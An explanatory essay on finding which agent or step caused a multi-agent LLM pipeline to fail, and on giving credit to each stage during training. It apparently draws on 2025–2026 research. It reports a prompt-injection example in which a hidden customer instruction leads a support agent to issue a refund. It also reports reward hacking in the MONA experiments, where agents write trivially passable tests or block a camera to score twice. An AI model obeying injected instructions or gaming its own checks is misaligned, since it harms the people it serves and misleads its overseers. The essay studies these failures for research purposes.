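Suppose five AI agents produce a market report. A planner chooses the questions, a researcher collects figures, a writer drafts the text, a verifier removes any figure without a source, and a publisher sends the report to the client. At step 2, the researcher invents a sales figure. The writer copies it, the verifier misses it at step 4, and the client rejects the report. The developers want to know which agent to repair, and two published rules give different answers.

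### Two definitions of the decisive error

The *decisive error* is the step that a given rule identifies as the cause of a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ(i,t) be the same run after someone replaces agent i's mistake at step t with a correct action. The candidates are then:

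C(τ) = {(i, t) : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0}

The rule blames the candidate with the smallest t.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead blame the step at which failure became inevitable:

t* = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation after step t fails

| Step | What the agent does | Would correcting it have saved the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
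|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner | Chooses sensible questions | Nothing to correct | Yes |
| 2. Researcher | Invents a figure | Yes | Yes, if the verifier removes it |
| 3. Writer | Copies the figure faithfully | Nothing to correct | Yes, if the verifier removes it |
| 4. Verifier | Approves the report | Yes | No |
| 5. Publisher | Sends the report | Nothing to correct | No |

Here C(τ) contains the researcher's mistake at step 2 and the verifier's at step 4, so under the earliest-mistake rule, the researcher caused the failure. Under the inevitability rule, the verifier caused it, because the run could still have succeeded until step 4. Chen and colleagues explain their rule with nearly the same example.

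Both definitions require some judgement. The publisher might notice the invented figure, so strictly speaking failure isn't inevitable until the report goes out. Chen and colleagues address this by asking whether some agent was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake, so their rule depends on the agents' roles, which the formula doesn't mention.

After correcting a step, Zhang and colleagues allow later actions to change "to ensure correctness". If these changes include repairing unrelated later mistakes, almost any first mistake would count as decisive.

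### Who&When and TraceElephant

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this problem, Who&When, from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled the team of agents for each task in 126 of the runs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The tasks are real-world questions that require searching the web, using files and doing calculations.

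Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for the failure in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. Automated methods identified the right agent in at most 53.5% of runs and the exact step in at most 14.2%.

The logs in Who&When record what each agent produced but not the full input it received. If a writing agent leaves out a warning, for example, the log may not show whether the agent received the warning. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably find the cause from these logs in at least 21% of the cases.

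The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs with full traces, including each agent's inputs, instructions and tools. It also includes the working systems, so developers can rerun them. With GPT-4o reading the traces, the best method that didn't rerun anything identified the agent that caused the failure in 65.9% of cases and the step that caused it in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%.

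Replay helped only a little, raising the scores to 66.7% and 33.3%. The three-point gain in identifying the step amounts to about seven more runs. A model proposes up to three suspect steps, and the system reruns up to each one with an altered input that steers the agent away from the mistake. The model then checks only the next three steps, which tests whether the agent's behaviour improves over those steps but not whether the whole task would have succeeded.

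Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. Accuracy in identifying the exact step was 8% when the labelled error fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. A bad plan may not cause visible trouble until much later, while a failed web search usually shows up at once.

The labels are uncertain. Before discussion, the three annotators' agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the answers counted as model errors may therefore be ones that a competent annotator would also have given.

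### The best scores of autumn 2026

Scores on Who&When have risen a good deal since 2025. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that aren't given the correct answer to the task, since it is often unavailable in real use. The table shows how often each method found the exact step that caused the failure.

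| Method | Hand-built team (58 runs) | Assembled teams (126 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| One model reads the whole log | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF, the best earlier method | 29.3% | 45.6% |
| EMFA, Liao and colleagues' method | 32.8% | 50.0% |

EMFA works backwards from the wrong answer to find which earlier outputs contributed to it. A model then marks where errors entered, spread or disappeared, and looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves up to four suspect steps, and the model judges which repair would have made the run succeed. EMFA's lead over CHIEF is two runs in the first column and about six in the second, so their ranking is uncertain. The gain over just reading the log is much larger.

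*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.2% for the assembled teams, but its method uses the correct answer, so that figure doesn't show that the method beats EMFA. In the paper's own comparison, averaged over six models, DCFA found the exact step in 44.8% of the assembled teams' runs, compared with 32.3% for the best rival method. For the hand-built team, the averages were 20.7% and 16.7%.

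Results from different benchmarks are even less comparable. *ASCon*, by Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), found the right step in 63.3% of test runs from TracerTraj, after training on other runs from that benchmark. On Who&When, without further training, it found the right step in 20.1%. Its predictions were more useful as input to another model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 22.3% alone and 43.5% when also given ASCon's predictions. The latter is 80 of the 184 runs, close to the 82 implied by EMFA's two scores.

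### High scores from surface cues

A method can score well without working out what went wrong. Xu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Auditing Failure Attribution* using Who&When Pro, a later benchmark in which researchers make an agent err at a chosen step and then let it continue. The step with the inserted error is therefore known for every run, but that error may look different from an ordinary mistake.

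In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple word-based classifier picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs, even though it looked at each step separately and couldn't compare it with earlier ones. Xu and Gao tested GPT-4.1 on one of those systems, a text game, and it found the faulty step in only 58.8% of runs.

The text game also had a cruder clue. The agent's recorded reasoning stopped after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs, so a rule that chose the last step with reasoning was almost always right. Models trained on these labels reached 99.7% to 100% accuracy. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost 31 to 99 percentage points, while models without that training lost at most 9.

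Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with natural ones. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% overall, but the classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The types of task also differ between the two groups of errors, which may explain some of the difference in scores. For debugging natural failures, the score on natural errors still matters much more than the overall score.

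### Counterfactual replay

EMFA and DCFA both use the word "counterfactual", but their models only judge what a correction would have done. *Counterfactual replay* changes a step and actually runs the rest of the task again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes an open-source tool that does this as follows:

1. Restore the exact situation before step k, including the agent's instructions, tools and message history.
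2. Have the same model make the decision at step k again. Its answer may differ, because language models choose their words partly at random.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, making every later decision afresh.
4. Score the outcome as good or bad, preferably by a fixed rule.
5. Repeat this many times and count the bad outcomes.

Since the recorded run failed, the estimated effect of step k is:

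effect of step k = 1 − share of bad outcomes after redrawing step k

Besides redrawing a step, the tool can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. If the researcher in the market-report example invents a figure every time, redrawing step 2 can save the run only by giving the verifier another chance to catch the figure. Forcing a correct figure at step 2 would show that a better researcher could have saved the run.

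In Shah's main example, a customer-support agent receives a customer's message containing a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The harm happens at the tool call, but the agent made the mistake one step earlier, when it decided to refund the order.

### Why early steps look guilty

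Suppose the support agent decides to give the refund 30% of the time it sees this message, and always carries out its decision. The tool would then find these effects:

| Step redrawn | Later steps also redrawn | Bad outcomes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Decision, tool call, confirmation | 30% | 70 points |
| Decide on the refund | Tool call, confirmation | 30% | 70 points |
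| Call the refund tool | Confirmation | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | None | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order appears to have caused the failure as much as the decision did, though nothing was wrong with the lookup. This happens because redrawing the lookup gives the agent another chance at everything that follows, including the decision. The same is true of any harmless step before a decisive one.

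Shah's *point-of-commitment rule* therefore attributes the failure to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval entirely above zero. Here that step is the decision, after which trying again no longer rescues the run.

The step that the rule identifies as the cause can depend on the number of runs. If the agent reversed its decision at the tool call 2% of the time, 20 runs would probably show no rescues, and the rule would identify the decision as the cause. A thousand runs would show about 20 rescues, and the rule would identify the tool call instead. A developer should therefore look at the size of each effect as well as the step that the rule identifies.

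If the researcher in the market report example invents a figure 20% of the time and the verifier misses an invented figure 30% of the time, redrawing the research leads to failure 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of the time. Redrawing the writing or the verification leads to failure 30% of the time, and redrawing the publication always does. The point of commitment is therefore the verifier's step. The rule gives the same answer as Chen and colleagues', but it doesn't use the fact that the verifier was asked to check figures.

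### Splitting blame with the Shapley value

Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. Testing one step at a time then counts the same damage twice, because avoiding either mistake would have prevented the failure. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoids this double counting.

To compute it, start with every step free to vary, then fix the steps one by one at what they did in the failed run. Each time, record how much the chance of failure rises. A step's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders of fixing the steps. With two steps, A and B, there are only two orders:

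blame for A = ½ × [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

Here v is the chance of failure when the steps in brackets are kept as they were in the failed run and the others vary. Suppose steps A and B each go wrong 30% of the time, independently, and the run fails only if both go wrong. Then v(none) is 0.09, v(A) and v(B) are each 0.30, and v(A and B) is 1.

blame for A = ½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

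B gets the same value, and the two add up to 0.91, the full rise from 0.09 to 1. Redrawing one step at a time would have given effects of 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one, a total of 1.61, which is far more than the actual rise.

Shah tested the tool on an artificial system that also had a total of 0.91 and an irrelevant third step. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and close to zero for the third. This is a useful check of the arithmetic, but Shah validated the tool only on small artificial systems with known causes.

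The cost grows quickly with the number of steps. An exact calculation needs v for every combination of fixed steps, and n steps have 2ⁿ combinations:

| Method | Runs for a 20-step task, with 10 runs per estimate |
|---|---|
| Redraw one step at a time | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Shapley value from 50 random orders | 50 × 20 × 10 = 10,000 |
| Exact Shapley value | 2²⁰ × 10, or about 10.5 million |

Shah's tool samples random orders and stops when it reaches a set budget, which makes the method affordable but less precise.

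### What replay finds in real coding runs

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied replay to a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified tasks. They restarted failed runs from many intermediate points and measured how often the agent went on to succeed. They defined a step's share of the blame as the drop in the chance of success at that step, divided by the chance of success at the start of the run. The shares add up to one, and a step that improves the agent's chances gets a negative share.

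In the market-report example, the chance of success is 94% at the start, 70% after the researcher invents the figure and zero after the verifier approves it. The researcher's share is 24/94, or 26%, and the verifier's is 70/94, or 74%. The Shapley value gives a different split:

| Method | Researcher | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction saves the run | All | None |
| Step at which failure becomes inevitable | None | All |
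| Point of commitment | None | All |
| Fall in the chance of success | 26% | 74% |
| Shapley value | 55% | 45% |

Shen and colleagues' method follows the order of events. When the researcher invents the figure, a verifier who catches 70% of such errors has yet to check it, so the chance of success falls only a little. The Shapley value averages the results from this order and the reverse. In the reverse order, the verifier's approval comes first, so the invented figure raises the chance of failure from 20% to 100%, and the researcher gets most of the blame. Neither calculation is wrong, but the choice between them would matter a great deal if developers used the shares as training rewards.

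Shen and colleagues also asked four AI judges to find the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. The judges gave 188 answers, 26 of which were "no mistake". Only 7 answers pointed to the place where the agent's chance of success fell most. At 66% of the steps the judges blamed, the measured chance of success didn't fall.

The judges may have found real mistakes at some of those steps. A mistake hardly lowers the chance of success if the agent usually recovers from it, or if the agent makes it on nearly every attempt, because then the chance was already low. Shen and colleagues also usually made only about 16 runs on each side of a blamed step, so they could easily have missed a small fall. But only 4 of the 95 distinct steps they tested showed a fall of 20 points or more, so the judges rarely identified the step where the task was lost.

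A practical test supports the measurements. Restarting the agent at the point where a fresh attempt was more likely to succeed raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge had blamed did not improve it.

The method took an average of 331 partial runs for each failure. Shen and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the runs they tried to reconstruct, because the replayed commands didn't reproduce the recorded results. Only 21 of 150 tasks had the mix of successes and failures that the method needs. It works by detecting a fall in the agent's chance of success, and there is no fall if the agent always fails the task.

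### Whether the replay matches the original run

Replay is informative only if the restored situation matches the one in the failed run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that comparing restored copies with one another can miss a mismatch. They saved 24 intermediate states of a system whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

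The saved states looked identical but left out the position of the random-number generator, which determined when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every copy matched the original. A developer who compared the copies only with each other would have missed the problem.

None of these mismatches changed the final result, and the test used a fixed script instead of a language model, so nobody knows how often they cause the wrong step to be blamed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every study of this kind to report how closely an unchanged replay matches the original run. They say none of the replay methods they reviewed, including those of Shah and of Chen and colleagues, came with this measurement.

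Exact agreement may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers, where the same input can produce different outputs. Researchers can then check whether unchanged replays succeed about as often as ordinary runs. Shah's tool also can't handle real actions with outside effects, such as sending a customer a refund. Each replay could send another refund, so the tests need simulated tools.

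### Failures without a single cause

All this assumes that the failure has a single cause to find. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have several reasonable explanations. They had three experts review 289 runs and mark every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

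Some of this disagreement reflects different ideas of how to do the task. If one expert thinks the agents should have searched the web first and another thinks writing code was a sensible start, they will blame different steps. In and colleagues therefore rank steps by how many experts marked them, and give models credit for a similar ranking. By that measure, models did much better than chance. The researchers conclude that benchmarks that accept only one answer make models look worse than they are.

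That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish how much worse. A ranking score is more forgiving than a test of the exact step, so a model can rank steps well and still fail to pick the exact one, even if the labels are perfect. The experts also read logs without rerunning anything. Their disagreement shows that logs are hard to interpret, but a replay might have shown that one of the disputed steps was the main cause of the failure.

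Other failures have several causes even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the researcher invents two figures at separate steps, and either one alone would make the client reject the report. Correcting only one would still leave the report rejected, so a test that changes only one step finds no decisive error. When no single correction can reverse a failure, DCFA's definition selects the error whose correction reduces the failure most, but here the two would tie because correcting either one alone reduces it by zero. The Shapley value divides the blame equally between them.

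The chance of success can also fall gradually. Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if one step accounts for at least half of the total fall, and *erosion* otherwise. About two-thirds of the steps their judges blamed were in erosion runs, which suggests that gradual decline is common. For these runs, listing the larger falls is more informative than naming one step.

### Causing a failure and having a duty to prevent it

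In the market-report case, the researcher introduced the error and the verifier failed to remove it. A replay can estimate how much each affected the outcome, but it can't show that catching the error was the verifier's job. The writer could also have looked up the figure, or the planner could have asked for two sources, and either would probably have kept the error out of the report. The verifier is different because the developers told it to check.

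Evidence of what each agent was supposed to do has to come from the agents' instructions and the design of the pipeline. In TraceElephant, removing that information while keeping the agents' inputs and outputs lowered accuracy from 66% to 57% for identifying the agent that caused the failure, and from 30% to 23% for identifying the step. Whether the reviewer failed on the `kernS` patch, whose fallback hides later errors, also depends on its instructions. If it was told to look for silent fallbacks, it failed at its job, but if it was told only to confirm that the tests passed, it did what the developers asked and the instructions were incomplete.

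A rule based on duty can also leave the source of an error uncorrected. If developers repaired only the verifier each time, the researcher could keep inventing figures, and catching them would depend on a single check. The earliest-mistake rule, by contrast, would leave a careless verifier in place whenever another stage had made the original error.

Neither kind of blame settles which agent to repair. In this example, the pipeline fails 6% of the time. Halving either the researcher's rate of invention, from 20% to 10%, or the verifier's rate of missed errors, from 30% to 15%, lowers that to 3%. The better repair is whichever takes less work or also prevents other failures, and studying one failed run can't show which one that is.

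The distinction matters more when people attach consequences to the answer. Wang and colleagues describe DCFA as an aid to diagnosis and warn against using it to judge or assign accountability automatically. Legal liability also depends on facts about the people and companies behind the agents. For their own purposes, developers benefit from writing down before a run what each stage must check and what it may take on trust, so that they don't define the verifier's job after learning what it missed.

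## Training a stage on downstream results

Developers can use downstream results to train a stage as well as to diagnose it. The simplest way is to give every stage the same reward, such as 1 if the whole pipeline succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose a planner writes a poor plan for the `kernS` repair, the coder ignores it, and the final tests pass. Training then makes both agents' choices more likely, including the poor plan. Good plans will succeed more often than poor ones, so such accidents will eventually cancel out, but that may take a great many runs.

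*Credit assignment* means estimating how much each step or stage contributed to a final result. Zhang (2026) explains in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* that a shared reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer, because one wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In one SWE-bench setup, agents took about 64 turns per task. Only 4 of the survey's 56 main methods were designed for teams of agents.

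### Running each alternative to the end

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, give each message its own credit with a method called C3. It uses counterfactual replay to produce a training signal:

1. Run the team once, record everything, and pick a point where an agent writes a message.
2. Have the same model write several alternative messages from the same input.
3. Insert each alternative at that point and let the later agents finish the task, several times over.
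4. Average the final rewards for each alternative.
5. Subtract the average reward of the other alternatives.

credit for a message = its average reward − average reward of the other messages

Suppose a planner writes three plans for the same task, and the later agents try each plan four times.

| Plan | Successful runs | Average reward | Average of the other two | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.375 | +0.375 |
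| B | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.625 | −0.375 |

Training then makes plans like A more likely and plans like C less likely. Plan B led to success half the time but gets no credit, because that is only the average for the three plans. On an easier task with averages of 1.00, 0.75 and 0.50, the three credits would be the same, so the planner gets no reward for being given an easy task.

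Deleting the planner's message and measuring the change in the result would be simpler, but it measures the value of having a plan at all and leaves the coder without one, which never happens in normal runs. Chen and colleagues prove that this can shift the credit of every plan at that point by the same amount, and that more runs don't remove the error. The plans' ranking stays the same, but comparisons between the planner and other agents become unreliable.

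C3's credits are correct on average, but each one depends on a small number of runs. If every run has an even chance of success, the standard error of a credit based on three plans with four runs each is:

√(0.25/4 × 3/2) = 0.31

The credits of +0.375 and −0.375 are barely larger than this, so the plans could easily rank differently in another set of runs. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 would take about 38 runs per plan.

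### How accurate the credits are

The usual alternative to running each message is a *critic*, a model trained to predict the final reward. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems, where one agent writes a plan and the other writes a solution. They ranked alternative plans by their average reward over 16 new runs each, then checked how closely each method agreed with that ranking.

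| Method | Rank correlation with the 16-run ranking |
|---|---|
| Critic trained on C3's runs | 0.29 |
| C3 with 4 runs per plan | 0.69 |
| Another 16 runs per plan | 0.73 |

C3 was therefore about as accurate as the test could show. Training the critic on two or four times as many runs did not close the gap. Once trained, however, a critic can score a message without further runs.

The better credits also improved the team's results on MATH500, a standard mathematics benchmark. The two agents solved 82.8% of the problems after training with C3, compared with 74.5% when every message in a run shared one score and 69.3% with a critic. These are averages over five training runs for each method, with a limit of 512 tokens on the agents' answers. On GSM8K, an easier benchmark, C3 and the shared score both reached 93.4%.

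The advantage was smaller in a second comparison with a limit of 2,048 tokens, for which the researchers trained one model per method. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 2.26 points with C3 and 1.17 with the critic. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic because it reuses the beginning of each run. For example, trying two plans with four solutions each takes 10 messages, while eight separate runs take 16.

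The signal can be much weaker in longer pipelines. Chen and colleagues compared four alternative first messages in each of several pipelines, then checked whether two halves of the runs ranked them in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Length was not the only factor, since the correlation was 0.46 for a workflow with four turns but only 0.16 for a chain of three agents.

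Most of the decline came from the messages rather than from extra noise. In the ten-agent chain, the team did about equally well whichever message the first agent wrote. A credit near zero therefore correctly reflects the message's effect on success, but it could hide a large difference in how much effort the later agents needed. If later agents can succeed with any plan, a reward for success alone gives the planner no incentive to make their work easier. A developer who wants handoffs that take little effort to use has to include the later agents' effort in the final reward.

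### What the record must contain

C3 works only if restoring the record restores everything that affects the rest of the run. According to Chen and colleagues, the record needs the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of every tool call, the contents of the agents' memory, and each decision about which agent acts next. A truly random component can be drawn again, which adds noise but doesn't bias the result. If anything else that affects later steps is missing from the record, the credits are unreliable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found an omission of this kind in their saved states, which left out the random-number generator.

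The mathematics teams met this condition easily, because each agent read only the problem, earlier messages and fixed instructions. A coding agent also depends on files, installed packages and running programs, so restoring its conversation isn't enough.

Zhang proves that an incomplete log can make it impossible to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent can fetch data with tool X or tool Y. It uses X on an office network and Y on a home network, each half the time, and always succeeds. The log records the tool but not the network. If X works on both networks and Y works only at home, always using X would succeed 50 percentage points more often than always using Y. The reverse is true if Y works on both and X works only at the office. The log would be the same in either case, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't help. To find out which tool is better, the developer has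 to restore the same network conditions and try the other tool.

### Separate credit for a plan and its execution

Sometimes training has to assign credit to two decisions at once, and a good second decision can make up for a bad first one. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Wu and Lu (2026) trained a planner that makes two such decisions. It first splits a task into subtasks, then chooses how a pool of AI workers should handle each one, for instance by giving it to one worker, combining several answers or holding a debate.

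For each task, they sample several splits, and for each split several ways of working. They then compute two credits:

credit for a split = average result with that split − average result over all splits

credit for a way of working = its result − average result with the same split

Suppose the planner tries two splits, each with four ways of working.

| | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
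| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Credit for the split | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Credit for each success | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Credit for each failure | −0.75 | −0.25 |

The way of working in the one successful run with split B gets a large credit because the other runs with that split failed. Split B itself still loses credit. With a single shared reward, that run would have made both the split and the way of working more likely.

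Using separate credits raised the planner's average score on eight benchmarks from 49.6 to 51.9. The gain was 3.4 points on the two benchmarks similar to its training tasks and 2.0 points on the other six. Much of what the planner learned was how to split tasks. When Wu and Lu kept the trained splits but gave every subtask to the same worker, the average was still 50.4.

They also penalized calls to workers in the second decision's reward, multiplying each result by a factor that shrinks as the number of calls grows. A failure with few calls still earns nothing, so the planner can't gain by giving up early. The penalty cut the average number of calls from 7.78 to 5.35 and lowered the average score only from 51.9 to 51.5. They didn't apply it to the splits, since a finer split isn't necessarily better or worse.

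### Why a training reward need not be split

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that sharing a team's proceeds among its members weakens each member's incentive to work when pay can depend only on the team's total output. Suppose two people share their income equally, and one of them could bring in another £10 by working an extra hour, which that person would do for as little as £6. The hour is worth working, but the worker would receive only £5 for it and so doesn't work it.

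Dividing the income differently doesn't solve the problem. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof in detail. Nobody can tell who has slacked, so to deter slacking, any fall in output must reduce each member's income by at least as much as that member would gain by slacking. When everyone is working as hard as is best for the team, a member who cuts effort slightly gains about as much as the team loses. If output falls by £10, each of five members must lose about £10, or £50 in all, but the team has only £10 less to divide.

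The problem can be solved if the payments don't have to add up to the output. Suppose two people together produce £100 when both work fully, which costs each of them £30 in effort. Each gets £40 if output reaches £100 and nothing if it falls short. If one works fully, the other would save at most £30 by slacking but lose £40. But if they produce £99, somebody has to take all of it away from them. Holmstrom gives this job to an owner outside the team. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) notes that the solution also relies on members not minding risk and doesn't generally work otherwise.

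A training reward is a number, not a sum of money, so a developer can give every stage the full final reward instead of splitting it. Splitting can do harm when a stage also has a second reward, such as a score on its own check, or a penalty. If the stage has neither, splitting does no harm, because halving the reward doesn't change which message scores highest.

Suppose a very detailed plan scores 0.3 higher on the planner's own check but lowers the pipeline's chance of success by 0.4.

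| Planner's share of the final reward | Gain on its own check | Loss on the final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Half | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Training favours the plan that helps the pipeline if the stage gets the full final reward, but with only half of it, training favours the plan that looks better on the check, much as a worker in the multitask model favours the measured task. Shapley values can cause the same problem if developers use them as rewards, because they divide a joint result into shares. C3's credits don't have to add up to any particular total, and in the example with three plans they add up to zero. C3 subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on the message it is scoring, so a better message keeps its full advantage.

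### An agent that writes its own tests

A stage that receives the full final reward also has a reason to influence how later stages measure success. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution, which was scored by those tests.

A second copy of the model graded the tests in between. It checked whether each test used valid input and expected the right output, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the code, and each character of code carried a penalty of 0.002.

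One problem was to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, given the lengths of its sides. Ten tests that all use isosceles triangles are correct, but a program that always answers "True" passes them. The rewards below use the experiment's weights but invented results, and leave out small rewards for formatting.

| | Varied tests | Ten isosceles triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Grade for the tests | 0.10 | 0.10 |
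| Share of the tests that the code passes | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Penalty for length | −0.30 (150 characters) | −0.08 (40 characters) |
| Total | 0.60 | 1.02 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the choice of tests according to the total, so it favours the second column. In practice, the agents learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, followed by code that didn't solve the full problem. Their measured reward became high, but their programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back.

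### Rewarding a forecast

The remedy that Farquhar and colleagues propose is *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. Ordinary training chooses an action a in situation s to make this sum as large as possible:

r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a written rule. The estimate can include effects any number of steps ahead, but it must not depend on what actually happens after the action. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, as long as the overseer can see why the plan is good.

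In the test-writing experiment, the grade for the tests served as the approval. MONA and ordinary training therefore had the same rewards, and differed only in whether the score for the code also affected the choice of tests. In the triangle example, MONA uses only the first row of the table for the choice of tests. Both sets of tests get 0.10 in that row, so the agent gains nothing from writing trivial ones.

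Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. The MONA agents had lower measured rewards but did better on the held-out tests. Agents trained by both methods tried the trick during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The approval didn't have to be very good, since the grader ignored whether the tests covered the problem.

Gemini 1.5 Flash could already solve problems like these, so the researchers artificially created room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this prompt also affected what the model tried during training. A model that starts with good habits might take longer to find the trick, or never find it.

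MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The agent can still write code that checks for the ten test inputs and returns the expected output for each. It can also earn reward by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. An agent might still write trivial tests by habit or by accident, because MONA removes the reward for doing so without adding a penalty.

### What a forecast costs

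An agent trained on forecasts won't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the AI program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer who scored moves by how promising they looked would probably have marked it down.

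How well MONA performs depends on the overseer's ability. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best strategy if the approval equals the reward expected when the best possible player takes over. If the approval equals what a human expert would go on to achieve, MONA does at least as well as that expert. So looking only one step ahead doesn't in itself limit performance, as long as the forecast is right. In 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of that time, where they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating. They intended it for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

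A good forecast may be hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduced part of a different MONA experiment, in which an agent on a small grid pushes a box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and scoring twice. According to the original study's result files, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs after ordinary training and in none after MONA. Heath also reran a simpler version.

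Heath then replaced the exactly calculated approval with one learned from examples. One model predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to cheating, and the approval was the first probability minus the second.

| Training | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
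| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned approval usually failed at the task, and an agent that can't do the task may not be able to cheat at it either. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original study, and mostly did one run per setting. Longer training could lead to better behaviour or to cheating. Heath's study doesn't cover the test-writing experiment, so it isn't evidence for or against that result.

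### Forecast or observed result

C3 and MONA give opposite advice about whether to run the later stages. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each action and used its result as the approval. The cheating came back, because the agent learned to influence the frozen copy. C3 also has a fixed copy of the team finish the task, so it would have the same problem. If it compared the two sets of tests in the triangle example, it would accurately give the trivial tests a credit of 1.02 − 0.60 = +0.42 and the varied ones −0.42, which would teach the agent to cheat.

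Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options between a pure forecast and ordinary training. The table applies them to the test-writing task, safest first.

| Basis for the approval | Example |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task | An engineer judges whether the tests would help her write the program |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | An engineer judges whether the tests would help the agent write it |
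| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | A prediction market estimates the value of the tests |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | An engineer writes the program, and the agent's tests score it |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulation | A copy of the agent writes the program, and the agent's tests score it |
| The real result | Ordinary training |

The third option shows that a forecast can also go wrong. If the market pays out on the measured score, traders who notice the trivial tests will bet on a high score. A critic trained to predict that score would make the same mistake. The overseer instead has to forecast whether the tests will help to produce a correct program.

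The argument for training on observed results is that forecasts miss a lot. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, AI judges rarely found the step where a coding agent's chance of success fell most. In the `parse-crontab` case, the problem became visible only in the third task. To forecast it, an overseer would have had to guess that later code would need the shared definitions. C3's lead over the critic also favors observed results, but that critic was a small-scale predictor of rewards, not an overseer who understood the task. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Farquhar and colleagues compared an overseer's forecasts with observed results for the same messages.

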